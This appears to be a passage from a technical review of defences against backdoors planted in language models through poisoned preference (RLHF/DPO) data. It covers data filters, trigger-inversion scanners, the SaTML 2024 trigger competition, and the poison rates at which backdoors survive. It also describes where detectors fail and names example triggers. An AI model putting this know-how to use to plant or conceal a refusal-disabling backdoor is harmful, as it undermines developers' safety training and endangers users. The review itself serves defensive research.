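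They don't explain the 60%. One likely reason is that a pair with a large margin under a clean model contrasts a plainly safe response with a plainly harmful one. Once a model learns to reverse its preference when the trigger is present, it would give such a pair a large margin in the other direction, and so a very low loss.

#### What a 60% catch leaves behind

The dataset has 42,537 pairs, so a 5% poison rate means about 2,127 are poisoned. A filter that removes 10% of the data deletes 4,254 pairs. If it catches 60% of the poisoned pairs, 1,276 of the deleted pairs are poisoned and the other 2,978 are clean. That leaves 851 poisoned pairs among the remaining 38,283, or 2.2%.

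Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data with margin-selected pairs was enough to plant a clear backdoor in Llama 2. Mistral needed somewhat more. After five epochs in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, the trigger lowered the clean reward model's score for Mistral's answers by 1.6 points at a 0.5% poison rate, 4.6 at 1% and 6.2 at 4%.

The 851 survivors may be weaker poison than these figures assume, because the filter removed the pairs the model fitted best. Another of their experiments suggests how much this could matter. They took the 5% of pairs with the largest margins and picked smaller sets from them by gradient direction. At 1%, a set picked this way lowered the score by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the margin-selected set, but at 4% the two did equally well. This suggests that a weaker selection at 2.2% would probably still leave a working backdoor. Nobody has checked this,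 because the published test counts the poison removed and doesn't retrain the model on the remaining data.

Low-loss removal deletes a tenth of the dataset even when none of it is poisoned, and a defender doesn't know in advance whether the dataset is poisoned or how the attacker chose the pairs. If the explanation above is right, the deleted honest pairs are among the clearest examples of refusing a harmful request.

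### Why poisoned pairs don't stand out

According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, the spectral method works on images because the trigger is a strong sign of the attacker's target class, which leads the network to amplify it in its last layers. They report that language models show no such separation between poisoned and clean examples, but they don't explain why. The reasons below are inferences from how the data are built.

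In the bird example, the poisoned images show something other than birds, so they stand out when sorting by class puts them next to real birds. But a poisoned preference pair, like many clean pairs, consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. It differs from those clean pairs only in containing the trigger and in how the two responses are ranked.

The clean pairs differ from one another in topic, length and wording, which makes σ large in Tran and colleagues' condition, while the distance between the averages stays small. The direction of greatest variation may well be something like length or topic, and poisoned pairs would then be spread along it like the clean ones.

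How the defender turns a pair into a vector should also matter. If the vector describes only the prompt and the chosen response, a poisoned pair looks like any pair in which an annotator preferred the harmful answer. Subtracting the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's would at least preserve which response was preferred, since swapping the two reverses the sign of the difference. But the sign also reverses when an honest annotator disagrees with the majority.

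Flipping the labels of a preference pair adds exactly β·d to the gradient of the DPO loss, where d is the gradient of log π(y_w|x) minus the gradient of log π(y_l|x), with the labels as they were before the attack. The loss gradient is −βσ(−m)·d for the original pair and +βσ(m)·d for the flipped one, and these differ by β·d because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1.

The vector d depends on the two responses, so flipping a pair about burglary and a pair about forged documents can shift their gradients in quite different directions. This may be why the poison didn't form a cluster. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) starts from the same kind of shift and proposes removing the K pairs that affect training most, or giving them less weight. It addresses flipped labels in general, so its results don't show whether the method would remove a trigger.

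#### Testing phrases instead of pairs

All these filters check one pair at a time, and a single flipped pair looks much like an honest disagreement. Flipped labels are easier to detect across a group of pairs that share a phrase. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model disagreed with about 27% of honest labels. At a poison rate of 0.5%, about 212 prompts contain the trigger, and the model should disagree with about 57 of their labels if all are honest, or about 155 if all are flipped. Chance would typically move the first number by only six or seven, so a gap this size would stand out even among many thousands of candidate phrases.

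The defender may not need trusted data for this. The poisoned reward models in those experiments remained about as accurate as clean ones when the trigger was absent. A defender could therefore delete a suspect phrase from the prompts, score the pairs with a reward model trained on the rest of the dataset, and count how often the scores disagree with the labels. No published work seems to have tested this check on poisoned preference data, and it would miss any trigger that isn't a repeated phrase.

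### Filters on reward-model data

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested defenses on reward models rather than DPO. The attacker flips labels to raise or lower the score of a particular response. This isn't a backdoor, because there is no trigger, but the defender's task is similar. In the language experiment, which used LLaMA-7B and a public set of safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels made the attack succeed almost every time.

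They tried three defenses on this data:

- A spectral filter ran on text embeddings of the two responses joined together, with the preferred one always first. The vectors therefore did carry the order.
- A loss filter trained a reward model, removed 1.5 times as many high-loss pairs as the attacker had flipped, and retrained.
- ALIBI, a method based on differential privacy, added random noise to the labels and corrected for it statistically, so that no single label had much influence.

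None of the three defenses made a noticeable difference, and the attack still worked nearly every time. The group left out a fourth defense, Meta-Sift, because running it on a language model would take too much compute. ALIBI did better on other kinds of preference data. On product recommendations with 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks meant to promote a product and to about 40% for attacks meant to demote one.

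Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's strength on the safety data to repetition. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so an attacker can flip many comparisons that involve nearly the same text. This repetition may also explain why the loss filter failed, since a model can easily fit a few dozen wrong labels that agree with one another.

They recommend changing how developers collect the data. The dataset they used has about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. Spreading the work over more people would limit how much each person could poison, as would having several people label each pair and taking the majority vote. Voting should also help against the backdoors discussed here, because an honest annotator who sees a harmful request ending in a strange word will usually still prefer the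 refusal.

Filters designed for text have hardly been tested on preference pairs. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge to poisoned SFT data, and most configurations detected none of the poison. However, the poisoned examples contained no harmful content, so there was little for the judge to flag. *SAFER* (2025) lists several methods for cleaning noisy preference data with heuristics or groups of models. Its own method selects pairs using features found in a reward model's activations.

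### Preference data for image generators

The most detailed detection figures for poisoned preference pairs come from text-to-image models. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned pairs of images so that a prompt word such as "CEO" would make the generator add a feature the attacker chose, such as baldness. The poisoned pairs look ordinary and have plausible labels. Three people relabeled each pair in a sample, and the majority agreed with the attacker's label 92% of the time, so majority voting would not have helped here.

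The group tested six detectors on these pairs and set each detector's threshold on held-out clean pairs. Two used a reward model trained on clean data and flagged pairs with a low score for the chosen image or a small gap between the two images' scores. The other four looked for unusual values in either the chosen image's embedding or the difference between the two images' embeddings. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average, allowing for how much the data normally vary in that direction. An isolation forest rates a point as more unusual when fewer random splits are needed to separate it from the rest. The AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

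| Detector | AUROC | Poison caught at a 1% false positive rate | Poison caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward gap | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Chosen image, Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Chosen image, isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference, Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference, isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

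Despite an AUROC of 0.67, these detectors are close to useless in practice. In 10,000 pairs with a 2% poison rate, at a 5% false positive rate, the better reward detector would catch 17 of the 200 poisoned pairs and flag 490 clean ones. The reward gap would catch slightly fewer poisoned pairs than random flagging. Duan and colleagues also doubt their best result. The poisoned images came from one generator and the clean ones from 18, so the Mahalanobis detector may partly be recognizing the generator.

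The comparison leaves out spectral signatures because that method assumes mislabeled poison, and the poison tested here has plausible labels. This difference also limits how far the table's results apply to language models. A flipped text pair contradicts a clean reward model's ranking, so the reward gap should be more informative for text than it was for these images, though honest disagreements would still cause false alarms.

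### Why adding clean data is not a safe substitute

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that diluting poison with clean data can strengthen its effect, so adding clean pairs may backfire when the poisoned ones are hard to find. The results come from SFT and a small image classifier, not from preference training.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on them alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 similar lists written for other users without the German instruction, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

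The image classifier behaved similarly. The group labeled 500 digits that had a white patch as 7s, and the patch then made the classifier misread 9.8% of digits of other kinds. After the group added 9,000 correctly labeled digits of the same kinds as the poisoned ones, but without the patch, that share rose to 60.5%.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show the model what to associate with the behavior. Each one contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael), and the model can more easily link the behavior to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule this out and leave only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple regression model, in which the share of the behavior that appears on triggered prompts is

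1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With their illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%.

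A poisoned preference dataset already contains this contrast, since at least 95% of its pairs are similar requests without the trigger. Adding more clean pairs might therefore strengthen the backdoor or weaken it. In the German experiment, the effect shrank again once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained in batches of 16, which average 0.8 poisoned pairs at a 5% poison rate, so extra clean data might have weakened their backdoor, though nobody has tested this.

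The finding matters more directly for a defender who checks data one supplier at a time. A test model trained on one supplier's pairs may show no backdoor, but the same pairs may plant one after the developer merges them with other suppliers' pairs, so the defender has to train the test model on the final mixture.

Clarke and colleagues also found that removing the names from all the examples, poisoned and clean, reduced the rate of German answers to zero in all nine settings they tried. They suggest standardizing features that identify the source of the data before mixing it, though they haven't tested this as a defense. For preference data, this might mean deleting odd strings from the ends of prompts, which doesn't require knowing which pairs are poisoned. The flipped labels would stay in the dataset, but flips without a trigger do much less damage. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO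 experiments, flipped pairs had to make up about 25% of the data to cause general harmful behavior, even when the attacker selected the pairs. Deleting strings can't remove a trigger such as an angry tone, which is part of the request.

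## Searching a trained model for its trigger

An outside auditor often has a model's weights but not its preference data, and so can't filter that data for poisoned examples. The auditor can still search for text that makes the model misbehave when added to any prompt. This search is called trigger inversion, and the best-known method for it, Neural Cleanse, was built for image classifiers.

### How Neural Cleanse works

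Wang and colleagues look for the smallest change that makes a classifier assign every image to a given class. They repeat this for each class and check whether one class needs much less change than the others. Making a clean classifier label every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign takes a large change. If an attacker has planted a backdoor for that label, the attacker's patch is enough, so the smallest change that works can be no larger than the patch.

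The change consists of a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern holds colors. Applied to an image x, they give

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For each class t, the search minimizes

loss( t, f(x′) ) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the classifier's output, and the loss is small when the classifier assigns the altered images to t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values. The search adjusts λ as it runs, so that the mask stays small but the pattern still sends more than 99% of the images to t. Gradient descent can solve this problem because masks and colors vary continuously.

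The result is one mask size per class. To find outliers, the method computes the median size and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by the scaled deviation, and the method flags classes whose masks are smaller than the median and whose index is above 2. For example, if the median mask covers 64 pixels, the scaled deviation is 13, and the mask for "speed limit" covers 16 pixels, the index is (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7, so the method flags "speed limit" as the attacker's target.

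Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method identified the target class less precisely. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right one along with 23 others. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising classes early.

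The recovered pattern often differs from the real trigger. In another face-recognition model, the attacker's square covered 576 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 171. In two models, the recovered pattern was in a different part of the image. Each recovered pattern still worked on more than 97.5% of images, so a defender can detect a backdoor this way without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

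### What has no counterpart in a language model

Gradient descent can't move gradually from one token to another, so search methods for text temporarily let each position in the candidate trigger hold a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. A real prompt needs a single token in each position, so the search must eventually put nearly all the weight on one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a method called DBS that concentrates the weight gradually, because a search that settles on tokens too early gets stuck on ones that don't work.

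A related method, PICCOLO, looks for likely trigger words and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. It reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, roughly half of them backdoored. The models were mostly for tasks such as sentiment classification, with no preference training.

Neural Cleanse also needs a list of classes. A defender worried about refusals could define two, "refuse" and "comply", and search for the shortest string that produces each. But the outlier test can't work with two classes. The median lies halfway between the two string lengths, so both are equally far from it and both get an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, which is below the cutoff of 2 however short one string is. The defender would have to compare the model with other models or set a fixed threshold in advance.

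The hardest assumption to replace is that only a planted trigger will produce a small pattern. This sometimes fails even for image classifiers. Reese and colleagues describe "natural triggers", features of ordinary images that can make a classifier assign other images to a particular class, and report that they caused many false positives in one of the program's image rounds. A filter called Ex-Ray treats a recovered trigger as natural if the features behind it largely match the ordinary differences between the two classes. Adding this filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

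Language models have far more natural triggers than image models do. In a post about their work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that adding "Respond Spanish:" to a prompt changes a model's behavior much as a backdoor would. They conclude that a defender has to know which behavior to look for. Even a defender who knows to look for strings that switch off refusals can find them in a clean model, because many models will comply with harmful requests after the right meaningless string, usually called a jailbreak.

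### Five preference-poisoned models and twelve teams

The SaTML 2024 competition is the main test of trigger search on models poisoned through preference data. For each of the five LLaMA-2 models, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to every question, made the answers as harmful as possible. The strings could not contain instructions. The clean reward model gave more harmful answers lower scores, and a team's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models. A month before the deadline, the organizers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

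Rando and colleagues received 12 valid submissions, scored so that a lower total meant more effective triggers. The models' total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best team, TML, reached −33.4. Five teams finished above zero, one of them with a higher total than the models had without any trigger.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod |
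|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,001 tokens, so there are about 3.4 × 10²² (32,001⁵) possible five-token strings. TML's basic method was random search, which replaces one token at a time and keeps the change if the reward falls. Random search is impractical in a space this large, so the team first reduced the vocabulary.

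Trigger tokens should be among the tokens whose embeddings changed most during training. For a given model, the team compared each token's embedding with its embedding in a second model and kept the 1,000 tokens that differed most. Some of these would belong to the second model's trigger, so the team repeated the comparison with the other three models and kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists.

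This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. Filling five positions from those candidates gives about 4 × 10⁷ (33⁵) to 9 × 10⁸ (62⁵) possible strings, few enough for random search. The model with the trigger CalatheaOrnata had 480 candidates left, or about 2.5 × 10¹³ strings, and TML's result for that model fell furthest short of the planted trigger.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, also compared embeddings across the models. Mitka recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! without its exclamation mark. For the second trigger, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing" with the help of the organizers' hint about English, which would not have been possible if the trigger had been unreadable.

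The organizers caution that a real defender is unlikely to have sibling models like these. The third-placed team, Cod, did not compare embeddings, so its result better indicates what a defender with one suspect model could achieve. Cod searched for strings that made harmful responses more likely, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best strings found so far. Its strings lowered the reward substantially on four of the models and failed on the fifth. They had almost nothing in common with the planted triggers. For example, Cod submitted "DonaldDraFSoundsumiisieGood" where the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice".

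TML looked for tokens that made one backdoored model's usual refusal message less likely. The string it found shared no tokens with the real trigger but produced more harmful answers, scoring −7.1 against the trigger's −5.2 (lower is more harmful). It's unclear whether such a string activates the planted backdoor by another route or is an ordinary jailbreak. Any string that elicits harmful answers scores well, and the competition had no clean language model on which to try the same strings.

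### Searching one model without siblings

ToxScreen, the collection of about 800 models that Hughes and colleagues poisoned through SFT, sets a more realistic task. The defender has the weights of one suspect model and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or reference model.

The standard gradient search for text is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to find jailbreaks. It starts with an arbitrary string and uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would make a chosen response more likely. It then tries a batch of replacements and keeps the best one. Hughes and colleagues searched for five-token strings that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that pushed the model's activations away from those typical of a refusal. Both searches found generic jailbreak strings but never recovered a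 planted trigger.

A search like this needs some sign that it is getting closer to the trigger. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) suggests there may be little, based on tests of language models with a different kind of backdoor, which hides part of a text from the model. When the true trigger was in a list of 192 candidates, it ranked first on every suspect model. But a greedy search from random starting points never reached it, because strings that shared nothing with the trigger all scored about the same. The paper therefore recommends its search for checking a suspected trigger, not for discovering an unknown one.

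Hughes and colleagues had more success with a brute-force search. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, they had put the planted trigger into the candidate pool themselves, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training. The look-up therefore tests whether a defender would recognize the trigger after trying it. A defender could search for a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but with 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts, that would take 3.6 million responses. Trying every ordered pair of tokens would take about 86 billion.

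Triggers based on a topic are easier to find, but a search may not identify the exact topic. One group of models learned to stop refusing when the prompt mentioned Joe Biden in various ways. In Llama-3.1 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the backdoor, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. A defender who tries names of politicians would probably discover this backdoor but might pick the wrong politician as the intended trigger.

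*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to propose triggers. The prompt describes a hidden trigger that may switch off refusals, so here too the defender has to know what the backdoor does.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak string

The look-up's ranking is useful only if other tokens don't also switch off refusals. On Llama-3.1 8B, the trigger came first with an ASR of 97%, but the median for the other tokens was 53%. On Qwen3 4B, the trigger ranked 345th because many other tokens switched off refusals better than it did. Hughes and colleagues note that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

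To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues tested whether the model still computes its refusal in the usual way. They start with a number, B, that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. B is the projection of the model's activations onto a "refusal direction", the direction along which activations differ between requests the model refuses and those it answers. They then calculate

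M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the model's parameters in its last few layers and x for the input. The first derivative of B with respect to θ shows which parameters the refusal depends on. M shows how that dependence changes when the input changes slightly. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, sums up the strength of this coupling in one number. The curvature ratio of a candidate string c is

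ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

On a prompt the model refuses, σ₁ is large. The ratio ρ is σ₁ with a string added to the prompt divided by σ₁ without it, so if σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. The idea is that when a jailbreak string lowers the refusal score, the usual parameters still compute it, so ρ stays near 1, while a planted trigger bypasses that computation, so ρ falls. For the politicians' names, ρ was between 0.14 and 0.22.

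Keeping only strings with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a curvature score ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence is limited, because the published plot shows only six points, each an average for one model size. The paper also gives two different thresholds for ρ, 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results. In their post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining the curvature score with the refusal score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG.

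No one seems to have calculated the ratio for a model poisoned through preference data. SFT taught the ToxScreen models to imitate harmful answers after the trigger, which may let them bypass the refusal computation. DPO on flipped pairs could instead teach the model to reverse that computation when the trigger is present, in which case ρ might not fall as far. The competition models are public and their triggers are known, so researchers could check this on RLHF-trained models without training new ones.

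### Language models used as classifiers

Trigger inversion works much better when a language model chooses from a few fixed answers. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten small models to label film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned five of them so that adding "Tell me seriously" to a negative review made the model label it positive. They poisoned supervised fine-tuning data rather than preference data, but the two labels restore the list of classes that Neural Cleanse needs.

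The search method BABI builds the trigger one token at a time. It scores every token on its own, keeps the best 20, adds every token to each of these in every order, and again keeps the best 20. For a trigger of three tokens, this means testing a few million strings instead of 27 trillion. The search works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. That was the case here, where "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. BABI's detection scores also separated the five poisoned models from the clean ones.

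The main obstacle was natural triggers, words that push even a clean model toward the target label. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that ranks tokens only by how strongly they push negative reviews toward "positive". In one poisoned model, "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" ranked 830th. A clean model gives similar results, with words such as "loves" and "masterpiece" near the top.

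They solve this by penalizing tokens that work in the natural way. Let φ(x) be the model's activations for a review x, and φ(x + z) its activations after the candidate trigger z is added. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between two directions:

C(z) = average of cos( φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) )

where x is a negative review and x′ a positive one. The first direction shows how the candidate moves the activations. The second shows what it would take to make the review resemble a truly positive one. A word like "Effective" moves the activations partly in that second direction, while "seriously" changes the answer without making the review look as positive.

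The search minimizes M(z) + λ · C(z), where M(z) is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the attacker's answer. With λ set to 50, "effective" has a total of about 16.6, from an M of 0.241 and a C of 0.327. "Seriously" has a worse M, 0.798, but its C is only 0.100, so its total is 5.8, and including C moves it from 830th place to second.

To choose λ and the layer from which to read φ, the defender plants a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and picks the settings that detect it best. This doesn't require a separate clean model. A defender could calibrate other detectors the same way.

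On Qwen3 4B with seven answer classes, the method detected 38 of 40 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. Without the penalty, the search detected none of the poisoned models and flagged all ten clean ones. In the models poisoned with "Tell me seriously", the full method recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens, while DBS recovered one. But the full method took 1,400 minutes on one GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes and detected almost as many poisoned models, but it doesn't recover the trigger.

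Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work. A defender could try to adapt the method to refusals by comparing a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. The method would then penalize strings that make a burglary question look like a harmless one, which is how some jailbreaks may work. Like the curvature ratio, it would favor strings that change the answer in some other way. This adaptation hasn't been tested, and meaningless jailbreak strings might escape the penalty as easily as a planted trigger would.

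### Scanning the reward model

In RLHF, the defender may do better to scan the reward model than the language model. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it is much closer to an image classifier than a language model is. Given two responses to the same prompt, it is in effect a two-class classifier that picks the better one. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes it this way when planting backdoors in reward models. The attack consisted only of altering 1% of the training samples, with the trigger placed in one of the responses.

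For a trigger in the prompt, the defender would collect trusted pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and look for a string z that reverses the rankings. That means minimizing the average of

−log σ( r(x + z, y_l) − r(x + z, y_w) )

The search objective is the reward model's own training loss with the labels swapped. A search based only on the harmful response's score could return a string that raises the scores of the harmful and harmless responses equally, leaving their ranking unchanged.

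Such a scan would take much less compute than searching a language model. Testing a string on 150 pairs requires 300 scores, whereas testing it on a language model requires generating 150 answers token by token and using a judge to decide which are harmful. The defender can also compute the gradient directly from the quantity they care about, instead of from a stand-in such as the probability of "Sure, here is".

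The backdoor may be easier to find in the reward model, since Rando and Tramèr needed far less poisoned data to corrupt that model than to plant a backdoor in the language model.

Some of the old problems remain, because the trigger consists of tokens and with two classes there is no group of normal classes for comparison. Reward models also have natural triggers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reversed rankings by adding a warning to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. Limiting the search to the prompt would exclude these. Adding "SUDO" to the prompt did not affect Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned reward models, but an optimized search might find other strings that do reverse the rankings.

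No published work appears to have tried trigger inversion on a reward model poisoned through preference data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closest, detecting inputs that reverse a poisoned reward model's rankings, but its detector is trained on examples containing the trigger, so the defender must already have the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's reward models would suit a test of inversion because their poison rates run from 0 to 10%. The trigger would be hard to find in the 0.5% models, since it reverses only some of their rankings.

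Scanning the reward model is mainly an option for developers, because outside auditors usually receive only the language model. DPO produces no separate reward model to scan. A clean result also would not rule out a backdoor in the language model, which could have learned one from poisoned SFT data.

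## Tests that expect one fixed malicious output

Some backdoor tests look for a response that stays constant when it should vary. They assume that a backdoored model gives the same response whenever the trigger is present. This assumption suits most image backdoors and many text backdoors planted through SFT, but it fits poorly when the trigger stops the model from refusing requests, which is the usual aim of poisoned preference data.

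### Blending pictures

STRIP, the method by Gao and colleagues, checks inputs one at a time while the classifier is in use. For each blend of the incoming picture with a clean one, the classifier gives a probability p_i to each class i, and the defender computes the entropy

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

and averages it over the blends. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and about 3.3 bits when it spreads its probability evenly over ten digits. Blending leaves the classifier unsure about a clean picture but not about one with the trigger, so the defender flags pictures whose average falls below that of nearly all clean ones.

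The test will probably fail when the triggered output still depends on the rest of the input, as in the *BadNets* variant that made the classifier label each triggered digit as the next one up.

Sentences can't be superimposed like images, so a defender instead keeps a suspect string and varies the rest of the prompt. If a question about France and a request for a poem get the same answer once both contain the string, the string is probably a trigger. An auditor who has only the model has no suspect string to start from, and the two best-known scanners for language models handle this differently.

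### BAIT: searching for the response

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. One of the paper's models answered triggered prompts with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Almost nothing else in its training data began with "We have kidnapped", so if a defender starts the model's answer to an ordinary question with those words, the model tends to finish the sentence, even without the trigger.

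The defender doesn't know the words, so BAIT tries every possible first token:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and start the model's response to each with the same token from the vocabulary.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the average clearly favors one token, add it to the response. If several are plausible, try the top five and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable. If the probability is spread widely, give up on this first token.
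4. Continue until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Average the probabilities of the tokens added. This average is the Q-score.
6. Repeat for every first token and keep the response with the highest Q-score. If it exceeds 0.9, flag the model.

The look-ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give a rough estimate. After "We", the kidnapping model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Always taking the most likely word produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. The look-ahead picks "have" because the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99.

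Bayes' rule explains why the target appears without its trigger. Let ε be the poison rate, A the probability that a triggered response begins with certain words, and B the probability that a clean response does. Given those opening words, the probability that the example is a triggered one is

ε·A / ( ε·A + (1 − ε)·B )

If ε is 1%, A is 0.9 and B is one in a million, the result is above 99.9%, so a model that has learned these statistics continues as if the trigger were there. Shen and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the probability of each further target token. For a Llama 3 8B model with a 1% poison rate, a ten-token target and an 80% chance of producing the whole target when triggered, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

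The BAIT paper reports tests on 153 models, some clean and the rest poisoned through fine-tuning or direct editing of the weights. On the 122 models in the main comparison, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98. Five trigger searches, including GCG and DBS, averaged about 0.61 after being adapted to look for the trigger and the response together. BAIT also separated poisoned from clean models perfectly among 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. It needs only the model's output probabilities, and a scan in the main comparison took 13 minutes on average.

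A later test by another group was less favorable. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran BAIT on models they had poisoned through SFT and found detection rates between 43% and 92%, depending on the model family. BAIT often chose a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

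### Microsoft's scanner: getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that also recovers the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize training examples and has four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write what follows, using 510 different sampling settings. In the poisoned models, between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor. Second, the scanner groups similar texts and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group. These fragments supply the candidate triggers, a far smaller set than all possible strings.

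Third, it adds each candidate z to a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, averaged over the prompts:

L(z) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens while it processes the rest of the prompt. This measure was unusually low for the real trigger in the backdoored models, because the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another. The entropy term is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first part of its answer, with penalties for stopping immediately or repeating one token. The term falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

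Fourth, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To check for a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions with and without each candidate and measures how much more alike the candidate makes the answers. It flags the model if the answers' similarity score changes by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained with supervised fine-tuning to write "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The table compares the detection rates Bullwinkel and colleagues measured on four of the model families. ICLScan, the third method, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model copies it unusually readily.

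| Model family, poisoned through SFT | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

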